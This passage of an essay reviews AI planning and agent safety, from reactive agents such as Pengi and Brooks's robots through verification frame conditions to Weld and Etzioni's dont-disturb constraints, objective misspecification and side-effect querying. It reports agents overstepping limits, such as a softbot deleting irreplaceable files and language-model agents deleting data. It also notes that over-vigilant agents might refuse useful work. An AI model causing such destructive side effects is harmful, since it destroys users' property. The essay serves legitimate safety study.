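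The NP-hardness result is limited too, because it applies only to plans whose order is still open. If the planner fixes the order, it can compute each state in turn, and the mistake about block D can't occur. Chapman expected this to move the work elsewhere, because a planner that commits itself early has to backtrack more often, but he acknowledged that nobody had proved it. Kambhampati and Nau, in *On the nature and role of modal truth criteria in planning*, later corrected parts of his analysis, including his treatment of what is possibly true in a plan. A planner also doesn't have to be able to check every possible half-ordered plan, because it can add ordering constraints to its own plan until the check becomes easy.

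Chapman listed three responses to his theorems: hope that the hard cases are rare, accept some faulty plans, or stop looking for a method that works in every domain. He explored the third. For anything that actions use up, such as space or fuel, a planner can take the starting amount, subtract everything that other steps might use first, and add only what other steps are certain to have supplied. For block D this gives 2 − 1 − 1 = 0, so the planner correctly concludes that there may be no room for A. He thought a few dozen such special methods might cover most interesting domains. But he doubted that people plan anything like TWEAK does, and suggested that they improvise and fix what goes wrong.

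### How Pengi plays

*Pengi* (Agre and Chapman, 1987) describes a program that improvises. The program, also called Pengi, plays a video game called Pengo, whose rules Spector summarises in *Situated Activity*. The player steers a penguin through a maze of ice blocks while bees chase it, and a bee that gets close enough kills it. The penguin and the bees can kick blocks to make them slide, and the penguin can kill a bee by kicking a block into it.

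Agre and Chapman (1988), in *What are plans for?*, work through a situation in which no block lines up with the bee. If the penguin kicks one block to the right, the block will slide until it hits another and stop directly in line with the bee. A planner could find a four-step plan: go to the left of the block, kick it, go round to the top, and kick it again. But the bee might wander off, another bee might attack, or somebody might kick the blocks out of position, so the program carrying out the plan would have to keep checking a long list of conditions.

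Pengi makes no plan. At each moment it looks for certain arrangements on the screen and acts on what it finds:

| What Pengi detects | What the penguin does |
|---|---|
| a block next to the penguin lines up with a bee, with no other block in the way | kicks the block |
| a block like this is near, but not next to the penguin | moves towards the block |
| no block lines up, but a kick would make one stop in line with the bee | goes to that block to kick it |

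These responses can produce the same four actions as the plan. But a program following the plan makes the last kick because it has reached step four, whereas Pengi makes it because the block is now in line with the bee. If the bee has moved, Pengi detects a different arrangement and does something else, without having to work out that a plan has failed.

Pengi's central system is a circuit whose output depends only on its current input, so it has no stored description of the board to update. Pengi does represent objects, but by their current role. A conventional program might label two bees BEE-34 and BEE-35 and track each of them, whereas Pengi has a term for "the bee I am chasing", which applies to whichever bee it is chasing at the time.

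Agre and Chapman rejected the conclusion some readers drew from this, that Pengi has no use for the future. Pengi looks for arrangements that tend to lead to particular events. The second row of the table contains a persistence default. Walking towards a block makes sense only if the bee is likely to stay in line with it, and Agre and Chapman justify the move by saying that the bee "might still be aligned" when the penguin arrives. They didn't need a theory of when bees stay put, because Pengi looks again at every moment and a wrong guess does very little harm. The same default would be much more dangerous if one mistake could be disastrous.

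Agre and Chapman still saw a use for plans. They drew on the anthropologist Lucy Suchman, who argued in 1987 that a plan is a resource people use in deciding what to do, but doesn't determine what they do. For example, Agre wrote directions from his flat in Boston to the subway: left out of the door, to the end of the street, straight over Essex, left up the hill and first right. Three people who didn't know the area all found the station with them. Agre didn't mention that Essex Street has no sign at that corner, that a fence forces a short detour, or that a driveway doesn't count as the first right. The directions also rely on walkers to disobey them if the street is full of garbage or dangerous-looking people.

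Agre and Chapman concluded that every plan depends on more shared understandings than anyone could write out. This is a better argument against following plans to the letter than against making them. It applies to constraints as well as predictions, since an instruction to walk to the end of the street includes an unstated constraint to avoid danger.

### Brooks's layered robots

*Intelligence Without Representation* (Brooks, 1991) makes a similar case with physical robots that ran unsupervised in ordinary offices. A conventional robot passes information along a chain of parts that interpret the sensors, update the model, plan, and drive the motors. Brooks instead built robots from layers that run in parallel, each with its own connection from sensors to action. In one early design, the bottom layer keeps the robot from hitting things, the next makes it wander, and a third makes it head for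 distant places. A higher layer can override a lower one, but the lower one keeps working if the higher one fails.

Dreyfus quotes Brooks's later explanation that a simulated robot of his could cope with the frame problem because it was "using the world as its own model". Suppose somebody moves the vase into the corner while a planning robot is picking up its box. The robot's model still has a clear route by the corner, so the robot will walk into the vase unless it checks. A robot with Brooks's bottom layer steers around whatever its sensors detect at the time. It needs no frame axiom for the vase because it stores no fact about the vase that could become false.

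This works for things the robot can sense. But somebody who takes an umbrella because of a forecast is responding to rain that hasn't started, and a robot sent to fetch a box from another floor can't sense the box until it gets there. Such tasks require some record of what is out of sight, and that record can go out of date.

Brooks allowed more representation than his slogan suggests. A 2020 retrospective, also called *Intelligence without Representation*, quotes his complaint that critics wrongly accused him of allowing none. He rejected traditional representation schemes and explicit goals, but accepted "partial models of the world". His article *New Approaches to Robotics* describes later robots that have representations, plans and goals, but no central model. These robots have much less to update than a planner with one large model, but the second premise of the argument still applies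 to whatever they store.

Brooks also tried to extend the approach from insect-like robots to a humanoid called Cog, which was supposed to acquire speech and hand-eye coordination. According to Dreyfus, it achieved none of its goals and ended up in a museum. Dennett, who worked on the project, blamed a shortage of graduate students. Dreyfus thought the project wrongly assumed that human intelligence is insect intelligence with more added, and he quoted his brother's comparison with a monkey that climbs a tree and claims progress towards the moon. One failed project doesn't show that the approach couldn't have gone further, but robots that can avoid office furniture are weak evidence that people manage without models.

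### Dreyfus and Wheeler on context

Dreyfus agreed with Brooks and Agre that detailed internal models were a mistake, but he thought they had only avoided the frame problem. Brooks's robots respond to a small set of fixed features, and Pengi's designers decided in advance everything that could matter in the game. Neither system learns that something new has become important.

His own argument begins with an infinite regress. Minsky had proposed giving programs descriptions of typical situations, such as a birthday party, that list the facts normally relevant there. (Minsky called these descriptions frames, in a different sense from McCarthy and Hayes.) To use the right description, the program must recognise that the situation is a birthday party. It must then identify which features of the scene are relevant to recognising this, which seems to require another description, and so on.

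Dreyfus held that skilled people never face this task, because they don't begin with neutral facts and then work out which ones matter. Following Martin Heidegger and Maurice Merleau-Ponty, he argued that experience changes how a situation looks. A teacher in a warm classroom feels drawn to open the window and pays no attention to the chalk dust in the corners. The teacher also takes for granted that writing on the blackboard won't affect the windows, even if the words are "open windows". When something significant changes, people treat everything else as unchanged, except what they know to check from their familiarity with the world.

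This is a convincing description of skilled behaviour, and it explains why teachers don't feel like R2D1, Dennett's robot that kept listing what to ignore. But it has people treat everything as unchanged apart from a few well-chosen exceptions, which is what designers wanted from a persistence default. Dreyfus still needs to explain how familiarity picks the exceptions. He also recognised the harder case of someone betting on a horse, who usually considers its age, past races and jockey, but can also see that it matters if the horse is allergic to goldenrod or the jockey has quarrelled with the owner.

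Dreyfus looked for a mechanism in the work of the neuroscientist Walter Freeman, who recorded the brain activity of rabbits as they learned smells. When a rabbit learned a new smell, the patterns for all the other smells shifted too. Dreyfus took this as a sign that experience can change what an animal finds significant without adding to a store of facts that it must search. He thought that a machine would also need a model of a human body, with human desires and a cultural background, to recognise the significance of details like the jockey's quarrel, and he considered building such a model hopeless. This requirement now looks too strong, because language models have no bodies and often recognise the importance of such details when a text mentions them.

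Wheeler was more sympathetic to robotics. He agreed that the phenomenon Dreyfus described was real, but argued that cognitive scientists had no reason to abandon their theories until someone showed how a machine could work that way. He divided the relevance problem into two parts. The intra-context problem is how a system acts appropriately within one kind of situation. The inter-context problem is how it copes when situations can change without limit and nobody can list them in advance.

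His example of the intra-context problem is a female cricket looking for a mate. Barbara Webb's robot model of the cricket turns towards whichever ear vibrates more strongly. The nerve cells between its ears and legs respond only to sounds with the rhythm of the male's song, so other noises don't affect where it goes, and the robot doesn't analyse sounds in general to select the relevant one.

A robot of this kind can even use a map. Wheeler describes one that heads for a light while avoiding obstacles, with a visual system based on a fly's eye. During each movement it builds a temporary map of obstacles relative to its own position, which it uses to choose the next movement. Because it makes a new map each time, it doesn't have to maintain the old one. This makes it a good counterexample to Dreyfus's claim that any use of representations brings the frame problem back, at least for the problem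 of keeping a model up to date.

The inter-context problem is much harder, and Wheeler conceded that no collection of such special mechanisms would obviously solve it. A cricket that needs to escape from a fire can't use its mating circuit. He suggested that the answer might lie in networks whose parts keep changing one another's roles. One example was a kind of artificial neural network in which simulated gases spread and change how groups of cells respond. These networks had managed simple homing and discrimination tasks, but Wheeler described the evidence as far from decisive. His division of the frame problem is more useful than his proposed solution, because it separates what Pengi and the cricket do well from what nobody had shown a reactive system doing.

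### Replies from the defenders of symbols and planning

Vera and Simon (1993), in *Situated Action*, rejected the claim that symbol-manipulating systems cannot interact quickly with a changing world. They argued that programs like Pengi were themselves symbolic, because "the bee I am chasing" stands for something and the program uses it to choose an action. Clancey (1993), in *Situated Action*, replied that their argument made a category error by treating the symbols people read and write as the same sort of thing as the processes inside their heads.

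The dispute over the word "symbol" has little bearing on the frame problem. The argument against planning concerns the work of keeping stored facts up to date. Pengi can have symbols and still avoid that work, because it reads their values off the screen at each moment. Vera and Simon's reply does weaken the broader claim that intelligent action requires getting rid of representations.

Brooks had argued that researchers should build complete agents in real environments instead of reasoning programs for toy worlds. In *Intelligence without Robots*, Etzioni (1993) accepted the need for real environments but pointed out that a computer's operating system is a real environment. He and his colleagues were building a "softbot", or software robot, that worked in UNIX. This let them avoid the difficulties of cameras and wheels, which Etzioni considered a distraction from the main questions of AI.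 The work led them back to planning, including how to plan with incomplete information and how to alternate between planning and acting.

Agre and Chapman had already criticised this kind of alternation. In their view, a system that replans only when something goes wrong is like a driver who changes direction only after hitting something. It also misses opportunities. Somebody going to the kitchen for a pen should stop if there is one on a desk outside the door, but seeing that pen wouldn't trigger replanning, because no step of the plan has failed. The objection applies to planners that check only whether the current plan still works, such as the one that controlled Shakey. A planner could look for better options more often, but this would take more computation.

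The shared argument therefore fails as a general case against planning. In the persistence sense, the third premise is false for well-described domains. STRIPS updates a model with little computation, and Reiter's axioms, published in 1991 after much of the critics' work, handle persistence within logic. In the relevance sense, the premise may well be true, but as McDermott observed, people miss relevant things too, so they may be planning with fallible methods. The critics established only that when looking is easy, an agent does better to look again than to rely on an old prediction.

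### What the designer decides

Reactive design also moves much of the work from the agent to its designer or, in the cricket's case, to evolution. Agre and Chapman designed Pengi by imagining common patterns of play and wiring in responses to them. The program combined these responses in useful ways they hadn't expected, but they reported that it "regularly does silly things" in situations they hadn't wired it for.

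The AI researcher Matthew Ginsberg objected that it would become impossible for a designer to specify a response to every situation, since 40 fluents already require about a trillion entries. Chapman answered in *Penguins Can Make Cake* with a program called Blockhead, which uses a small circuit to solve a block-stacking problem of Ginsberg's. Blockhead's visual markers pick out the few blocks that matter at each moment, so the circuit doesn't need a separate response for every arrangement of the rest.

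Blockhead is a counterexample to the claim that a reactive system must be enormous. It is small because Chapman knew which features of the problem mattered and gave it markers to find them. In Dennett's story, the designers could do the same for R1 by wiring in the rule "if there is a bomb on the wagon, take it off first". The robot would then save its battery without considering the colour of the walls, but only because the designers had already decided that bombs on wagons were relevant.

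For the vase, the designer has to make two such decisions, choosing a sensor that detects the vase and how close the carried box is to it, and a response that keeps them apart. If Brooks's bottom layer happens to do both, the vase stays intact even though nobody put `vase-intact` in a goal. If the sensors measure the clearance of the robot's body but not of the box, the vase breaks. A reactive robot can't make a false prediction about the vase because it makes no predictions, but for the same reason it can't compare two routes and reject the one that would do damage. Any limit on what it may change has to be built into its responses from the start, a difficulty that Daniel Weld and Etzioni acknowledged in 1994 when they proposed ways of making software agents safe.

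## Specifications and planners that say what must not change

To build a limit into an agent, someone must first work out how to state it. In the early 1990s, researchers in software engineering and in planning both needed to state that a program must leave most things alone. The software engineers' counterpart to the frame axiom was the *frame condition*, which requires a program to leave something unchanged, whereas a frame axiom predicts that an action will do so.

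### Crediting one account

A procedure specification describes what a piece of a program should achieve, but not how. The usual style gives a precondition, which must hold when the procedure starts, and a postcondition, which must hold when it finishes. For a procedure that credits a bank account, these might be:

- precondition: the amount is greater than zero
- postcondition: the account's new balance is its old balance plus the amount

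Suppose Ana has 100 in her account, Ben has 200 and Cleo has 300, and a program is supposed to credit 50 to Ana. The postcondition requires Ana to have 150 afterwards. It puts no condition on Ben's or Cleo's balance, so the program meets the specification even if it also sets their balances to zero, or takes Ana's 50 out of Ben's account.

Borgida, Mylopoulos and Reiter, in *"And nothing else"* (1993), blamed the lack of a way to say that a procedure "changes nothing else (unless otherwise explicitly stated)". They connected this with the frame problem in AI, which Reiter had been working on for years. The obvious repair is to add that every other account keeps its balance, but the bank's program also stores addresses, overdraft limits and interest rates, and each of these needs its own clause in every procedure that should not change it. Borgida and colleagues gave examples of specifications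 that became long, cumbersome and hard to change.

The problem was worst in object-oriented programming, where a programmer can define a new type of object by extending an old one. If a savings account is an ordinary account with a record of interest added, clauses written for ordinary accounts don't cover that record. In *The frame problem in object-oriented specifications*, Borgida (1992) had already found that most of the features he wanted for such specifications caused difficulties with frame axioms. The three researchers returned to the subject in a journal article, *On the frame problem in procedure specifications* (1995).

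Reiter's approach to actions also works for the bank. Instead of listing everything that each procedure leaves alone, the designer can list the procedures that may change each variable:

the balance of *b* changes → the procedure credits *b* or debits *b*

This line covers every procedure in the program, including one that updates addresses. In a planner, such a line describes the world, so somebody has to correct it if the world behaves differently, but when a program doesn't meet its specification, somebody has to correct the program. The line can still support predictions. A programmer who credits Ana and then pays Ben's rent of 200 needs to know that Ben still has 200, and can rely on this if the crediting procedure meets its specification.

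### Clauses that list what may change

Several programming tools now use a shorter method, in which the programmer lists the memory locations that a procedure may assign, and the procedure may not assign any others. The documentation for OpenJML, which checks Java programs against specifications, explains that listing the unchanged variables is impractical because the specification would have to cover every variable that a caller can see, and some of those aren't visible from inside the procedure.

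Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier, calls procedures "methods" and uses a `modifies` clause:

```
method Credit(a: Account, amount: int)
  requires amount > 0
  modifies a
  ensures a.balance == old(a.balance) + amount
```

The verifier tries to prove that the method's code writes to no existing object except `a`, and reports an error if it can't. When it checks the rest of the program, it can assume that crediting Ana leaves Ben's account alone, without rechecking the crediting code. A clause can also name a single field of an object. In the manual's example, a method changes one of an object's six fields, and naming that field replaces five statements that the others stay the same.

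If a method has no `modifies` clause, Dafny allows it to change only its own local variables and any objects it creates. A planning goal has the opposite default, because the goal {`box-at-window`} permits every change it doesn't mention. A programmer who forgets to list an account the method needs to change gets an error message and can add it, but if a designer leaves the vase out of a goal, the resulting plan may break it.

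Facts that depend on other facts need a further clause. For example, suppose a program has a function that checks whether a list is sorted, and a method changes a different list. The verifier must establish that the first list is still sorted. Dafny requires functions to declare which memory they may read, so the verifier can check that the method changed none of it. STRIPS had kept similar records of which basic facts each derived fact depended on.

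Dafny also restricts types that extend other types. The new version of a method may modify only what the old version was allowed to modify, so code written for ordinary accounts still works when somebody passes it a savings account.

Programmers still have to write these clauses. In *Framing the frame problem (new paper)*, Meyer (2015) counted framing among the "most vexing" open problems in verification and proposed inferring the clauses from ordinary postconditions. His method also computes what the code actually changes, using an analysis of *aliases*, which are different names for the same object. In the bank example, crediting Ana's account leaves Ben's balance unchanged only if the two don't share an account.

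A list of permitted changes suits a procedure better than a planning agent, because a procedure's author knows how it will work. Someone who asks an agent to free some disk space leaves the choice of method to the agent, and may not know which files it will need to change or delete.

### An agent told to free disk space

Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics (a call to arms)*, instead approached this problem by listing what an agent must not change. They were working on Etzioni's softbot, which used UNIX commands and the web to carry out people's requests. Its planner was sound, meaning that any plan it returned would reach the goal if the planner's assumptions held. Etzioni and Weld (1994), in *A Softbot-Based Interface to the Internet*, pointed out that soundness isn't enough, since several plans can reach the same goal "with different side effects".

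"The First Law of Robotics" (1994) takes its title from Isaac Asimov's fictional law that a robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. Its main example is a softbot, or software agent, told to bring disk use below 90%. The softbot does this by deleting irreplaceable LaTeX files (the source text of papers) without first copying them to tape. In another example, a construction robot fills a pothole but leaves a steamroller, lumps of tar and an oil slick on a busy highway. Thirty years later, language-model agents have deleted people's data in much the same way as the softbot.

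Weld and Etzioni considered giving the agent a utility function, which ranks whole states of the world. They decided against it because the agent would have to look for the best plan, and in the worst case might have to examine every plan. They wanted an agent that would accept any plan that reached the goal and broke no constraints. They also considered making the agent prove in a general logic of time that each action was harmless, but thought this would take far too much computation.

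Their constraint for serious harm is `dont-disturb`. For the LaTeX files, it could be:

dont-disturb(written-to-tape(f) ∨ isa(f, file))

The variable *f* stands for anything, so the constraint covers every file. The condition in brackets is that *f* has a copy on tape or still exists as a file. It becomes false when somebody deletes a file that has no copy on tape.

The formal definition compares each later state with the starting one. Let W₀ describe the world at the start and Wⱼ describe it after the plan's *j*th action. Let *C* be the condition, and let *Cθ* be the condition applied to particular objects, such as `paper.tex`. A plan satisfies dont-disturb(*C*) if, for every *j* and every *θ*:

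if W₀ ⊨ Cθ, then Wⱼ ⊨ Cθ

Whatever satisfied the condition at the start must still satisfy it after every action. The agent doesn't have to repair violations that already existed. If all of Gore's files should be private but one is already readable, the agent can leave it readable.

A set of `dont-disturb` constraints can never be inconsistent, because an agent that does nothing satisfies all of them. Suppose one user wants every file to be readable and another wants every file to be private. As standing requirements, these contradict each other, and in general no program can determine whether a set of such requirements is consistent. As `dont-disturb` constraints, they mean only that the agent must not change whether any file is readable. Weld and Etzioni express this with a single constraint on the contradiction P(x) ∧ ¬P(x). Under their definition, that constraint forbids nothing, because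 it protects only what is true at the start, and a contradiction is never true. Two separate constraints, on P(x) and on ¬P(x), have the intended effect.

When the constraints conflict with the goal, `dont-disturb` takes priority. If the softbot can free enough space only by deleting files that have no copy, it should refuse the request.

### Disavow, confront, evade or refuse

The planner tests every action before adding it to a plan. A function called *violation* compares each effect of the action with each constraint and returns the conditions under which the effect would break the constraint. If an effect makes *P* false and the constraint protects *P* ∨ *Q*, the function returns ¬*Q*, because the effect breaks the constraint only if *Q* is also false.

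Suppose the planner considers deleting `paper.tex`. The effect is that `paper.tex` is no longer a file, and the function returns "`paper.tex` is not on tape". Because there are circumstances in which the deletion would break the constraint, the planner has to choose one of four repairs:

| Repair | When the planner can use it | For deleting `paper.tex` |
|---|---|---|
| Disavow | The effect was already true at the start | Unavailable, because the file existed |
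| Confront | The effect happens only under some condition, which the planner can make false first | Unavailable, because deletion has no such condition |
| Evade | The planner can ensure that the constraint still holds after the action | Copy the file to tape, then delete it |
| Refuse | Always | Leave this deletion out and look for another way to free space |

Disavowing is useful for temporary files. If the softbot creates a file while it works, that file didn't exist at the start, so deleting it breaks no constraint. Dafny makes a similar exception for objects that the method itself creates.

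*PDDL* (Ghallab, Howe and colleagues, 1998), a manual for a standard planning language, includes a problem that can illustrate confronting. A briefcase has a paycheck inside it, and moving the briefcase also moves whatever is in it. The planner must get the briefcase and a dictionary to the office but keep the paycheck at home. If "the paycheck is at home" were a `dont-disturb` constraint, the planner could confront the threat by taking the paycheck out first. Similarly, Dennett's first robot would have taken the bomb off the wagon if its designers had given it a constraint to leave the bomb in the room and an action for unloading it.

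Comparing an action with a constraint takes time proportional to *e* × *c*, where *e* is the number of effects and *c* is the number of basic statements in the constraint when it is written in a standard form. Checking an action with 5 effects against 20 constraints of 2 statements each takes about 200 elementary comparisons. Most of the repairs also take little computation. For example, disavowing takes time proportional to the size of the description of the starting state.

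These figures cover only the check. Planning itself remains hard, and the constraints can make it easier or harder. Refusing an action leaves the planner with fewer options to explore, but the planner may then have to search much deeper for a safe plan, or may never stop searching. The check can be too cautious if the planner hasn't yet decided which file an action will apply to. The planner may then miss a safe plan, though it won't accept an unsafe one. Weld and Etzioni believed that fixing this flaw could make the check take exponential time.

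### Cleaning up afterwards

`Dont-disturb` is too strict for many everyday limits. An agent searching old mail may have to uncompress some files, and nobody minds as long as it compresses them again. For such cases Weld and Etzioni defined `restore`. A plan of *n* actions with goal *G* satisfies restore(*C*) if, for every *θ*:

if W₀ ⊨ Cθ, then Wₙ ⊨ Cθ or G ⊨ ¬Cθ

This definition applies only to the final state and exempts any change that the goal itself requires. Under restore(compressed(f)), the softbot should recompress the mail files when it finishes, except any that the user asked for in uncompressed form.

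Verification languages differ in much the same way. Dafny forbids a method from writing to anything outside its `modifies` list, even if the method restores the old value before it ends. ACSL, a specification language for C programs, allows such temporary writes.

The order of priority is `dont-disturb`, then the goal, then `restore`. The planner first finds a safe plan without considering tidiness. It then goes through the plan's effects, adds a cleanup goal for each mess, and abandons any cleanup goal it can't achieve. Cleaning can make a new mess, such as crumbs knocked to the floor by wiping a counter, so the planner checks the cleanup actions too.

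What happens to the vase on the robot's route would depend on the constraint. With dont-disturb(vase-intact), the planner rejects the straight route and goes round by the corner. With restore(vase-intact), it may choose the straight route in the first phase, then find no way to mend the vase in the second and abandon that cleanup goal. Weld and Etzioni acknowledged this weakness. If the planner reconsidered its route whenever cleanup failed, it might have to search every possible way of reaching the goal. They hadn't met the problem in the cases they investigated, and thought this was because most actions in software and in kitchens can be undone. That seems right for compressing files, but their main example is about deleting files, which may not be reversible.

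They wanted agents to have two further qualities, which they could only sketch. A *thrifty* agent would use as little of any valuable resource as possible. They recognized that some use is unavoidable and that the difficulty is deciding how much to allow. To find the thriftiest plan, an agent may have to compare every plan that reaches the goal. They had rejected utility functions to avoid this search.

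A *vigilant* agent would prevent people from harming themselves, as Asimov's clause about inaction requires. A computer that asks for confirmation before deleting all of someone's files is a simple example. Weld and Etzioni suggested naming a person in each constraint, so that an agent could clean up after Sam or after everyone. They guessed that users would find such an agent extremely annoying. It wouldn't know what other people were trying to do, so it might tidy away something they were still using. It might also refuse useful work and spend all its time checking for danger.

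### What the guarantee depends on

The method relies on the assumptions of classical planning, including complete information and a world that only the agent changes. On a shared computer, other people change things too. If a user saves a new file after the softbot has started, the definition doesn't protect that file because it didn't exist at the start. The softbot could disavow deleting it, as it would for one of its own temporary files. Weld and Etzioni listed weakening the assumptions of a static world and complete information as the most important open question.

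They also avoided the ramification problem by ruling out general laws from which the agent could infer indirect effects. Each action's description must therefore list everything the action changes, and the guarantee depends on that list being complete. Suppose a constraint protects a program that reads `paper.tex` every night. If the description of deleting the file doesn't mention that program, the check finds no conflict, and the planner treats the program as unaffected.

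Somebody also has to list the constraints. The variable *f* makes this much easier, since one line protects every file, including those nobody thought of. But whoever writes that line must realise that deleting files is a danger and that deletion is acceptable if there is a copy on tape. For the pothole, the writer would have to think of steamrollers, tar and oil, or find a general description that covers them all. A constraint forbidding every change would be shorter, but it would also stop the robot from filling the hole.

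Learning from experience might reduce this work. In *Inferring and Applying Safety Constraints to Guide an Ensemble of Planners*, Rebguns, Green and colleagues (2008) used a Bayesian method to learn safety constraints for managing airspace, and other methods to determine how much each planner contributed to a violation.

Etzioni and Weld's softbot worked, but in 1994 they described their safety ideas as "preliminary and as yet unimplemented". Four years later, Weld co-wrote the PDDL manual, which includes the usual persistence default and an optional field for safety constraints. Only the default became a routine part of planning. Planning.wiki, a reference site on the language, rates the group of features that includes safety constraints as poorly supported or unsupported by planners, and as rarely or never used.

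### Making reactive agents safe by design

Weld and Etzioni expected researchers like Agre, Chapman and Brooks to suggest instead that designers make a reactive agent safe by carefully engineering how it interacts with its surroundings. Weld and Etzioni objected that designers would have to do this for every goal the agent might have, and that a general-purpose agent has many. They added that designers would have to re-engineer the agent for each user with a different notion of harm.

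The objection about goals is too broad. In Brooks's robots, the layer that prevents collisions works the same way wherever the higher layers direct the robot. *Guaranteeing Safety in Spatially Situated Agents* (Kohout, 1996) shows that designers can sometimes prove such an agent safe. The paper relates the safety of a robot among moving obstacles to the number, size and speed of the obstacles and the robot's top speed. It gives exact conditions for a simple version of the problem and sufficient conditions for a more realistic one. This is good evidence about collisions, which are harmful whatever the robot is trying to do, but it doesn't show that designers could do the same for every kind of harm.

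Even a reactive agent could use a simple form of `dont-disturb`. The constraint has to hold after every action, so a filter could check each command just before it runs and block the deletion of any file that has no copy on tape. The same filter would work for every goal, but it could only block commands. An agent without a planner would need a ready-made response to copy the file first, and it might discover that it was stuck only after doing half the job. The planner can find these problems before it changes anything.

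The objection about users is stronger. A planner takes its constraints as input, so a user can add one without anyone rebuilding the agent, whereas Pengi's limits are part of its wiring. But this helps only if the planner's model can represent what the user cares about. If a user wants the modification dates of old files to stay the same, and the action descriptions don't include dates, a designer has to add them to the description of every command that alters a file.

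## The cleaning robot and the vase: objectives that leave things out

Weld and Etzioni's constraints protect only what somebody thinks to list. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) asked how a robot could avoid doing damage without such a list. Their paper describes five research problems about accidents in machine learning and illustrates them with an imaginary robot that cleans an office. The box and the vase are their example of the problem they called "avoiding negative side effects".

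A designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but the robot might also short out an electrical socket or damage the walls, and a designer can't identify and penalise every possibility. The designer's real goal is closer to "perform task X subject to common-sense constraints on the environment". Amodei and colleagues, who compared the difficulty with the frame problem in a footnote, thought the problem deserved a general solution because very different jobs share the same constraints. For example, a painting robot and a cleaning robot should both avoid knocking over furniture.

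### How indifference becomes damage

An objective that mentions only the box gives the same score whether or not the vase survives. This does no harm by itself, because a robot with two equally quick routes might take either one. It becomes a problem when breaking the vase brings what Amodei and colleagues call "even a tiny advantage". With the earlier discount of 0.9, the straight route was worth 0.081 more than the corner route. With a discount of 0.999, the difference is less than a thousandth of a point, but a robot that maximises reward will still go through the vase every time. A robot that accepted any reasonably good route would sometimes avoid the vase.

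Amodei and colleagues also expected side effects to be bad on average, because people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves. A random change to an office is more likely to spoil something than to improve it. The cleaning robot's job is an exception, because the mess is also part of the existing surroundings and removing it improves them.

In *Of myths and moonshine*, Russell (2014) had made the stronger claim that a system whose objective depends on only some of the variables it controls "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". He compared this to King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for when everything he touched turned to gold.

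Suppose a car's only objective is to reach the airport as soon as possible. Going faster always shortens the trip, so the best speed is the car's top speed. The temperature inside the car doesn't affect the journey time, so the objective gives no reason to change it. Russell's argument therefore needs a link between the omitted variable and the stated ones. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, a reply to Russell, says his claim is likely to hold when a system pushes its stated variables to unusual values, but that this is less obvious when they need only reach ordinary ones. A car that has to arrive by noon, with two hours to spare, gains nothing by speeding.

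### A theorem about omitted goods

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved a version of Russell's claim under these assumptions:

- The world has several attributes, and people always prefer more of each.
- The attributes share a limit, so giving up some of any one makes room for more of any other.
- Each attribute has a floor below which it can't fall.
- The robot's objective rewards more of some attributes and omits the rest, and the robot raises its score as far as it can.

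Their example is a content recommendation system. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and the community's well-being, which all compete for users' limited attention.

A version with two goods is easier to follow. Let *r* be revenue and *w* well-being, each measured from its normal level, with the shared limit r + w ≤ 0. Their combined value to the designer is

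U = 10 − 2⁻ʳ − 2⁻ʷ

Each extra unit of a good is worth less than the one before, and a shortage of either becomes steadily more costly. The system starts with *r* = −1 and *w* = 1, where *U* is 7.5, and its objective is revenue alone. Where it ends up depends on the floor for well-being:

| Floor for *w* | Final state | Value to the designer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | *r* = 0, *w* = 0 | 8 |
| −1 | *r* = 1, *w* = −1 | 7.5 |
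| −3 | *r* = 3, *w* = −3 | 1.9 |
| −5 | *r* = 5, *w* = −5 | −22 |

Well-being always ends at its minimum. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem generalises this by showing that if the process settles in some final state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum there. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly, use the room this makes to raise an attribute in its objective, and get a higher score, so the process wouldn't have settled.

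The top row shows that this outcome can be good, since 8 is the best value available. By the second theorem, it can also be disastrous. For any value, however low, the robot will eventually push *U* to that value or below if the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough. This holds for every incomplete objective exactly when, for every *u*, the set of possible states worth at least *u* is compact. Loosely, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or bad. The condition fails if *U* is r + w, because every way of dividing the attention is then worth the same, so moving all of it to revenue does not lower *U*.

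The theorem relies heavily on the shared limit. If the vase were away from every route, breaking it wouldn't speed up the delivery, but the model excludes such cases by assuming that every loss allows a gain. A robot that delivers one box and stops can also do much less damage than one that can keep raising its score. The theorem is therefore better evidence about open-ended objectives, such as maximising revenue, than about one-off tasks.

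Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also studied remedies. If the robot could hold every omitted attribute constant, any rise in its score would be a real gain. They acknowledged that this is hard when the attributes are numerous and unknown. Alternatively, a person can keep updating the objective. In the two-good example, rewarding revenue is right at first, because revenue is scarce, but the person should stop the system when *r* reaches 0. This works only if the robot doesn't waste resources and changes the world slowly compared with how often the person steps in. If the robot could waste resources without limit, the only safe choice would be to switch it off immediately.

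### Asking what may change

Several researchers instead looked for ways to recover the missing constraints. In *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018), the robot asks a person which features of its surroundings it may change. It starts with a complete model of those surroundings, made up of features such as the position of a box. Some features are free to change, some are locked, and the rest are unknown. The robot treats unknown features as locked until a person says otherwise, which is the same default as in Dafny's `modifies` clause.

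In one example, the robot has to turn off a switch. The quickest path dirties a carpet, and others involve opening a door or moving boxes that might contain something fragile. The robot works out the best route for different combinations of features it might be allowed to change. It needn't ask about a feature that none of these routes would change.

Since people dislike long questionnaires, the robot may ask only once, about a few features. It picks the question with the smallest worst-case regret. Suppose the route it knows to be safe takes 10 minutes, a route over the carpet takes 4, one through the door takes 7, and it may ask about one feature. If it asks about the carpet, the worst case is that the carpet is off limits but the door would have been fine, which wastes 3 minutes. If it asks about the door, the worst case is that the door is off limits but the carpet would have been fine,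 which wastes 6 minutes, so it should ask about the carpet.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method in 1,500 simulated trials on a 6 × 6 grid with ten carpets in random places. It always found a question as good as the best one from an exhaustive search, and took less time. Its advantage over simpler methods was largest when many features mattered and the robot could ask about only a few. The trials had no human participants, so they did not test whether people would answer the questions reliably.

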